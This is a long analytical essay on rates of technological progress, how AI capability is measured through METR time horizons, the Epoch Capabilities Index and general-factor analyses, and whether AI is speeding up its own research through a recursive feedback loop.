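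Batteries and solar panels are the best evidence against Smil's generalization. He counts solar cells among the products that benefited from the revolution in electronics, but battery cells are a product of chemistry, and their price has fallen just as fast. The rate of progress also depends on what one measures. While the price of solar panels fell by 12 per cent a year, the efficiency of the best silicon cells rose by only about 2 per cent a year, from 6 per cent of the sunlight in 1954 to about 27 per cent seventy years later. Efficiency is limited because a cell can't convert more light than falls on it, but prices can fall for a long time as factories get bigger and better.

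Computing itself has advanced at different rates, depending on the measure and the period. Smil (2023) reports that the performance of the best processors grew by 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, by 23 per cent a year until 2011, and by less than 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. Growth in transistor counts has slowed much less. The largest 2008 chip he mentions had 1.9 billion transistors. Doubling every two years would have brought that to about 240 billion by 2022, and Nvidia's H100 of that year had a third as many. "Efficiency's brief reprieve" (Koomey 2015) reports that the energy efficiency of chips running at full output doubled every 2.7 years after 2000.

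Smil concludes that rapid exponential growth in computing will soon end. The 4 per cent figure doesn't justify that conclusion for AI, because AI developers run thousands of processors in parallel and care about their combined output. Kressel, in an essay on the OECD's website, argues that a single metric is a poor guide to any fast-moving field, because new innovations can take over from exhausted ones, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. This warning applies equally to predictions of continued growth that rely on one metric.

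### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law looks like effortless growth because the usual chart leaves out the cost. Bloom and colleagues, four economists, put it back. They start from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If 100 researchers once produced growth of 2 per cent a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. In many economic models, research productivity stays constant, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth for ever.

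To test the assumption, Bloom and colleagues needed a consistent count of researchers across decades. They divided spending on research and development by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For chips, they added up the relevant spending of about 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. This effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

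The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. A narrower definition of relevant research gives an eightfold fall. Counting only Intel and AMD gives a 352-fold fall, but that is a poor measure of the whole industry, since Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues found much the same elsewhere. US corn yields rose steadily while research on better corn seed grew 23-fold. In medicine, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Exceptions include cancer research, where productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and cotton, where it rose over forty years if research on pests and weeds is included.

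In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers two objections. The first is that researchers were also pursuing other goals, such as chips that use less power and crops that resist drought. But for this to explain the whole fall in research productivity, the share of chip research devoted to density would need to have dropped from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is hard to believe. The second is that steady effort might naturally add a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. A cook who invents one recipe a year increases a collection of ten by 10 per cent and a collection of a hundred by 1 per cent, without getting any worse at inventing. Clancy accepts this point but answers that people expect steady percentage gains, and that sustaining them has taken ever more effort.

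Life expectancy seems to grow by fixed amounts. In the United States it rose by about 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years per decade after 1950. The slowdown somewhat supports Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother. The later rate is a little over two months per year, about half the gain Kurzweil says medicine now delivers.

This evidence undermines the idea that technology speeds itself up without further effort, though it doesn't imply that growth must stop. Chips improved at a steady rate for more than forty years. Chip designers used each generation of computers to design the next, which is about as direct a feedback loop as any industry has, but they still needed 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace. A rich society can hire that many researchers for one industry, but it could not hire enough scientists to do the same for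 every crop, disease and building material at once. This is a plausible reason why most of the rates in the table are so low. The limit would loosen considerably if machines could do the research.

### When a field becomes computational

The best reply to Nordmann and Smil is that once the main work in a field becomes computation, the field starts to improve at something like computing's pace. The speech implants are a modest example, since much of their recent progress came from better decoding software. Gene sequencing is a stronger example. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 by the late 2010s, halving roughly once a year, which is faster than Moore's law.

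Medicine as a whole did not advance as quickly as sequencing. Bloom and colleagues estimate that drug research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, even though sequencing was already getting much cheaper by 2007. Productivity had partly recovered by 2014, to a fifth of its 1970 level. Sequencing was one step in a long process, and the other steps did not get cheaper at the same rate.

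Protein structure prediction supports the reply more clearly. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and experimenters had worked out about 200,000 shapes in half a century. In 2022 Google DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million, made with its AlphaFold system. They vary in accuracy, but many are good enough to replace months of laboratory work. However, AlphaFold had unusual advantages, because decades of experiments had supplied both the data to train it and the correct answers to test it against.

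Drug discovery has fewer such advantages. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company reached a candidate molecule in early 2021, after about eighteen months. The first evidence that the drug might help patients came in late 2024, from a trial with 71 participants, and appeared in a journal in 2025. AI shortened the early chemistry but not the clinical trials.

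MIT reviewed a much-cited paper on AI in materials science and concluded that it "should be withdrawn from public discourse", according to a comment on *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* The paper, by former MIT student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials. For a time it seemed to be direct evidence that AI was speeding up materials science as well.

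The broadest test so far is *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The study collects public records of discoveries, made with or without AI, and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data. METR audited the results but expects that some mistakes remain.

The sharpest acceleration is in finding software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft's annual rate rose about two and a half times, though only 1.3 per cent of its entries credit AI. The practical consequences have grown more slowly. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed rose by 45 per cent from the previous six months, but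 the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10 per cent. Exploitation can lag behind discovery by months or years, so that gap may not last.

METR finds a probable acceleration in mathematics, though it is hard to measure. Combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed papers from the same server in June and found no increase in results per paper and no fall in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022.

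Lists of famous open problems are a better guide because mathematicians drew them up before AI could solve any. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and people solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In about the first seven months of 2026, they solved two more and half of another, and AI contributed to one of the full solutions and to the partial one. A mathematician also found, with AI help, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial equations and is on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration, which is fair given so few cases. But as recently as April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that, as far as he knew, language models had not made a single discovery.

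METR's third group, optimization problems, is the hardest to reconcile with the reply. In these problems people try to make a program faster, smaller or stronger, and METR finds no clear acceleration in any of the seven it tracks. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13 per cent faster in its 2022 release and 0.6 per cent faster in 2025. These problems are entirely computational, and anyone can easily check a claimed improvement. If becoming computational were enough to accelerate progress, progress on these problems should have been among the first to accelerate.

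METR finds this puzzling too, and offers several possible explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities, or language models may be better suited to some problems than to others. Some of the series are too sparse to show a change yet. Gurobi, for example, publishes only one release a year. Finally, an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to publish it, so public records could miss an acceleration in the field where the companies are trying hardest.

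## Can machine intelligence be measured on a single scale?

Crops, drugs and airliners have improved more slowly than chips, so forecasters who want to show progress as a single rising line increasingly plot the capability of AI itself. They reason that machines with greater general ability will eventually speed up work in every field. This version of the one-dimensional progress assumption requires a measure of a machine's general ability. The two main measures in 2026 forecasts are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

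### How METR and Epoch AI draw the line

Researchers usually compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a single benchmark can't show a long-term trend, because models soon get nearly everything right and scores on the harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) avoided this problem by using the time humans take to complete tasks as a common unit of difficulty.

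1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. The first version had 170, from single steps that take a person a second to research problems that take eight hours or more.
2. It pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very long times than an ordinary average does. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
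3. Each AI model attempts each task six times, with software tools.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones.
5. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve for a model's chance of success is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. Its 80 per cent horizon was about 4 hours. Taken at face value, these figures make b equal to 1, so the chance of success is 16/(16 + t), with t in hours. That gives 94 per cent on a one-hour task, 20 per cent on a 64-hour task, and 99 per cent only on tasks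 of about ten minutes or less. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI agent can work by itself. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. The even chance of success at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR tested a GPT-5 agent, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Human time predicts success well across the whole range from seconds to days, but other factors determine which tasks of similar length an agent can complete.

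Epoch AI uses almost the same equation, but without any timing. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that the model's score will be about 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. If an old model took only an easy test and a new one took only a hard test, they can still be compared through models that took both. Epoch fixed the scale's arbitrary units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable.

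*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest figures. This update of 20 November adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that with the new tasks, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The table shows that figure and Lee's earlier ones beside Epoch's scores.

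| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | 167 |

The two measures clearly rise together. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs* is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Epoch finds that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule, those rates mean a doubling about every four months, close to METR's own figure. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the rule was fitted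 to the models METR had tested.

AI progress is exponential when measured in hours but close to linear when measured in ECI points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units like those of the Celsius scale. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but it can't show how much better. This makes it harder to tell whether AI is accelerating. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That change is a real finding about the index, but whether ability itself grew 1.9 times as fast depends on whether a point near the top of the scale represents the same gain in ability as one lower down.

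### How far away is a working year?

Suppose a forecaster picks 2,000 hours, a person's working year, as the task length that would matter. That is about seven doublings from 16 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) published an enlarged set of tasks and two doubling times: 89 days for models since 2024, and 196 days for the whole record since 2019. Seven doublings take about 1.7 years at the first rate and about 3.7 years at the second. If the count starts in March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, models would reach 2,000-hour tasks in late 2027 or at the end of 2029.

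The November figures give a date in between, the spring of 2028. Going from a 40-hour week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at 3.6 months each, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release.

Because these forecasts assume exponential growth, changing the target moves the date less than one might expect, just as an error about the human brain hardly moves Kurzweil's date. Raising the target from one year of work to a forty-year career adds about 1.3 years at the fast rate and 2.9 at the slow one. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 sets Claude Mythos Preview back two doublings.

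The doubling time matters more, and it depends on which years the forecaster counts. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong's mirror site, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That share can't keep multiplying once it is large. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

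METR also had to choose a curve, and an exponential fitted the data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic because the data show no slowing so far and because early data can't determine a logistic's upper limit, as with Modis's fits to world population.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to the vertical axis of METR's graph, which expresses a model's ability as the time a task takes humans and counts a 50% success rate as ability. He praises the tasks as diverse and well made, and METR's technical report for its warnings about what the results cover. One task, which took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, is to write a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones. He also complains that METR's blog and tweets left out the report's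 warnings, after which people on social media predicted that AI would handle most messy hour-long tasks within a year.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* questions the human completion times. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional network, and the first graph used 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, about three per task. METR paid testers by the hour, so slow workers earned more. Witkin also found that about a third of the groups of tasks he could identify had solutions publicly available online, which models might have seen in training.

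Some of these faults matter much less for a forecast than for a single score. If every human time is twice too long, every horizon is too, and correcting the error delays any given target by one doubling time without changing the slope of the line. The pay scheme also included bonuses for speed, and whoever finished a task fastest got a full hourly rate multiplied by the average time, which should have discouraged dawdling. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more damaging, because it would change the slope. Few people complete a task that takes days, so the human times are probably least reliable at the top of the graph, which is where forecasters extrapolate from. Leaked solutions could also change the slope, since newer models are more likely to have been trained on them.

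Witkin's best objection is about how realistic the tasks are. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work harder, such as scarce resources, other agents to deal with, and mistakes that can't be undone. On the messier half of these tasks, no model in the first study reached a 30 per cent success rate. Witkin thinks this should have been the main finding. METR replied that models were improving on the messier tasks at about the same pace as on the clean ones, which would mean that messiness delays progress but doesn't prevent it. But even the messier tasks had to be scorable by computer, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

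In its November update, METR tested some abilities that the original graph left out. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The likely explanation is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody knows for months whether the choice was good.

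### What happens on real research tasks

The energy writer and technologist Ramez Naam compared the graph with records of actual work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents complete the tasks that the companies' own researchers give them, sorted by how long each task would take a person. Naam used these figures to find the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, and compared it with the 80 per cent horizon that the benchmarks imply.

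| Company | Real tasks, 80% success | Implied by benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |
| OpenAI | about 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |

He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for faults in the tools the agents use.

Part of the gap comes from measuring human time in two ways. METR's testers are new to a task, like a new hire, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the benchmarks overstate performance on real tasks only three- or fourfold, which is about two doublings, or seven months. If none of it applies, the gap is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half. A fixed gap of either size postpones the forecast by less than two years.

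Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's published success rates show how this can happen. Between March and October, its agents went from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the midpoints of those two bands gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16, which suggests that the agents got better at long tasks faster than they became reliable at short ones. This is a rough calculation, since only two points determine the curve and 16 minutes lies well outside both bands, but it fits Naam's claim.

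The answer depends largely on how much reliability a job needs. A researcher who can check the output and try again benefits from a tool that works half the time. Someone who wants to hand over a job without checking the result needs one that works 80 per cent of the time, or much more often. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they delegated harder problems each month, the success rates would understate the progress.

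METR has also tried measuring AI agents in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1 per cent took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived checking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls its cost estimates very uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, a model that finishes well-defined programming tasks several times faster than a contractor can be poor value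 for making small improvements to a system that experts have already tuned.

### Is there a ladder at all?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, which different minds have in different proportions. He rejected the common picture of intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that rises from mouse to chimpanzee to genius and then to machines. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither ranks above or below a person on a single scale. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney likewise argued in 2026 that there is no single ladder of intelligence for machines to climb.

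Even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, a machine that surpassed people in every kind of thinking would still be smarter than humans. This is how Good defined his ultraintelligent machine in the 1960s. A decathlon is similar. Its ranking depends on how many points the rules give for each event, so different rules could produce a different winner, but an athlete who beats a rival in all ten events is better under any rules.

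Kelly's second argument is that design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything. That is true of brains, which have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. A company that sells AI has more freedom, because it can run several specialized models behind one product and give each of them a calculator.

Present systems seem to fit Kelly's picture better than a single scale. AI helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, yet agents at Google fail one time in five at jobs that would take a researcher nine minutes. Even within OpenAI's research department, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known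 open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A newsletter report does not confirm the result, and even with a computer-checked proof, mathematicians must make sure that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. The other examples show that AI's abilities are uneven whether or not this proof is confirmed.

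METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined, starting from different levels. A thousandfold difference is ten doublings, so if this pattern holds generally, the weakest fields would trail the strongest by three years at the current pace. Machines would then not overtake people at a single moment, but a three-year lag would matter little to a sixteen-year forecast. Unevenness is a much bigger problem for the forecast if some abilities are growing more slowly or not at all.

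### The general factor

The case for a single scale starts with the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed a "general factor" behind all the marks. Researchers have since applied the same statistics to AI models. They look for the one number per model that best reproduces its scores on every test, and calculate how much of the variation between models it accounts for.

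A single scale accounts for most of the variation in language models' test scores. David Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that one factor explained 85 per cent of the variance. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that one factor explained about 80 per cent and three explained about 97 per cent, on tests that ranged from general knowledge to programming.

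Ruan and colleagues also used models' scores on simple tests to correctly predict their performance on more complicated ones, including tasks where a model acts as an agent. This is more persuasive than measuring explained variance, because a real general ability should allow correct predictions about tests outside the original set. The ECI also depends on some common factor, since it estimates a model's scores on tests the model never took.

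Other analyses find more than one dimension of ability. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI identified the second-largest pattern in Epoch's data and named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored so high on it. Models with high scores do well at agentic tasks but worse than expected at vision and mathematics.

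A general factor is therefore a good summary of how existing models differ on existing tests. But forecasters must also assume that untested abilities will rise along with the factor, and the statistics can't show this.

AI models' scores on different benchmarks would rise together even if the skills behind them had little to do with one another, because later and larger models have had more of nearly everything and their developers work on all the popular benchmarks at once. Size, training data and release date affect models' scores much as age affects children's abilities. Between four and fourteen, children with larger vocabularies also have bigger feet and jump further, and a single factor, age, would explain most of the differences between them. Because of age, shoe size would predict how far a child can jump quite well, but age would be useless for predicting who can swim, which depends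 on who has had lessons.

The abilities that machines lack altogether are also the least likely to appear in the data. A test that every model fails contributes nothing to a factor analysis, because the models' scores don't differ. Benchmark designers also tend to write problems that current models can partly solve and that a program can mark. METR's researchers got a result of this kind when they rejected every evaluation that models had designed. The scores were all zero, so they showed no trend.

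High scores have misled people before. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. That history favours neither side, because language models later became useful, and a forecaster who had trusted the rising scores would have done better than one who dismissed them.

A system with uneven abilities can also have large effects without matching people at every task. Software developers had to deal with a surge of newly discovered vulnerabilities in 2026, regardless of how well the models judged philosophical arguments. How far the effects spread depends on whether people can separate the parts of a job that machines do well from the parts they do badly. A radiologist's employer can't easily do this if the same person must read the scan, talk to the patient and take responsibility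 for the result. A team that trains AI models often can, because a researcher can choose the experiment and leave the code to an agent. For an intelligence explosion, machines would need only the human abilities used in AI research. But METR chose its judgement tasks because they are part of that research, and OpenAI's staff still think people there are better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue. One staff member, who works on the first stage of training, was not at all sure that this would last long.

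## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. If this help brings the next model sooner, and the next model helps more, the feedback loop that Good described in the 1960s has begun. Forecasts of a transformation within about sixteen years rely on this loop more than on anything else. If technology improved only at the long-run rates seen in crops, steel and drugs, most of life in 2042 would look much as it does now. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement shortens the wait for the next one, so AI can help with its own development for decades without causing one.

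### A threshold for the feedback loop

Economists who study research often use an equation like this one:

dA/dt = c · A^f · R^l

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent f describes how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as when good programming tools help people write better ones, and negative if they make later ones harder, as when researchers have already found the easy ideas. The exponent l describes how progress grows with research effort. It is usually below 1, because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress when they duplicate some of one another's work.

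If a fixed number of people do the research, R is constant, and the percentage growth rate rises only if f is greater than 1, which is true of few technologies. But if AI does the research, R grows with A. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A. For example, a company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher on the same computers. The equation then becomes dA/dt = c · A^(f+l), which gives hyperbolic growth when f + l is greater than 1. When f + l is less than 1, AI still improves itself, but each doubling of A takes longer than the last.

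Suppose the first doubling takes one year. If f + l is 1.1, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into about 15 years. If f + l is 0.9, each takes 1.07 times as long, and only about 11 fit into 16 years.

| Years | f + l = 0.9 | f + l = 1 | f + l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 10 | 16 |
| 14 | 10 | 14 | 40 |
| 16 | 11 | 16 | infinite |

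Eleven doublings is still a roughly 2,000-fold improvement, so a loop that never runs away could change a great deal. The three cases are also hard to tell apart early on, because after five years they differ by only one and a half doublings, which noisy data could easily hide.

As long as f is below 1, f + l exceeds 1 whenever each sustained doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of the technology. Older technologies give a rough idea of where this threshold lies. The 18-fold rise in chip research reported by Bloom and colleagues is about four doublings of effort. It accompanied about 21 doublings in transistors per chip, or about five for each doubling of research, which is far above the threshold. Research on corn seed doubled four and a half times over some forty years while yields roughly doubled once, which is far below it. Ideas became harder to find in both fields,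 but only chips improved fast enough to have sustained a runaway loop if they had been able to do the research.

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and computing power doesn't double just because the software gets better. If total research effort rises only with the square root of A, the condition changes from f + l > 1 to f + l/2 > 1. With f at 0.5 and l at 0.6, the loop meets the first condition with a total of 1.1 but fails the stricter one with 0.8. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

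Tom Cunningham and colleagues modelled whether these feedback effects could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. METR's *Notes* introduced their paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in July 2026. They did this work before METR had examined Anthropic's internal data.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects only to the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. David Chalmers, for example, discusses the possibility of a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months,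 and then becomes infinite. Thorstad thinks claims like these are so unlikely initially that they need very strong evidence.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are always the hardest to catch. He argues that AI researchers might fish faster but would still empty the pond, and that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

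Critics answered this in the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that standard growth models assume strong diminishing returns and still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and output can pay for more AI workers. In the equation above, f falls as ideas get harder to find, but f + l can still exceed 1 if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Thorstad knows this and cites models that include both effects. He treats diminishing returns as a reason to demand better evidence, not as proof that an explosion is impossible.

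Thorstad then argues that the evidence offered so far is poor. Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries still lay ahead. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but didn't design computers.

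Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. He divides the design effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it, and expects an explosion if effort is high while difficulty stays low. According to Harris's summary, part of his evidence was that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad correctly points out that the effort rose enormously, but his own conclusion about chips still fails, because they improved by five doublings for each doubling of effort, which would still have been enough for an explosion.

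His distinction between local and global evidence holds up best. A measurement of f + l describes the present, and the sum could fall as the easy improvements run out, so a loop might start above the threshold and then drop below it. This rules out confident forecasts of unlimited growth, but a short explosion remains possible. If the loop lasted only ten doublings, AI technology would still have improved a thousandfold.

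Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Improving hardware requires mining materials, building factories and supplying energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. A commenter on the summary objected that the inputs to AI aren't independent. When data runs short, developers can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that need less. When new algorithms are hard to find, they can train larger models. Such substitution is common in AI development and weakens the claim that one slow input must stop all progress. It works less well for physical steps, because even with better algorithms, chip factories take time to build.

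Physical limits are a weaker objection to a near date. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, so they can't keep shrinking for long. But AI can also speed up its own development through better software, more chips and different designs. Physical limits make it almost certain that growth will end, but they don't show that it will end within the next sixteen years.

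Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Transistors per chip increased 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, and found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

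These results depend on the unit of measurement. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had named one. METR published one the following year, the time horizon. People can reasonably doubt that it measures intelligence, but an intelligence explosion requires AI to do more and more research, whether or not intelligence grows exponentially in any particular unit. The amount of research AI does has to be measured inside the companies that build it.

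### How much research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the series and expected Claude to lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

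AI doing a larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because what people still do may take just as long as before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher produces.

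Under a simple formula, eight times as much code could mean about twice as much research. If coding counts for a third of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by the cube root of eight, which is two. This assumes that code is as useful per line as it was before 2025, and no more verbose. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude, rather than another person, checked the mathematics.

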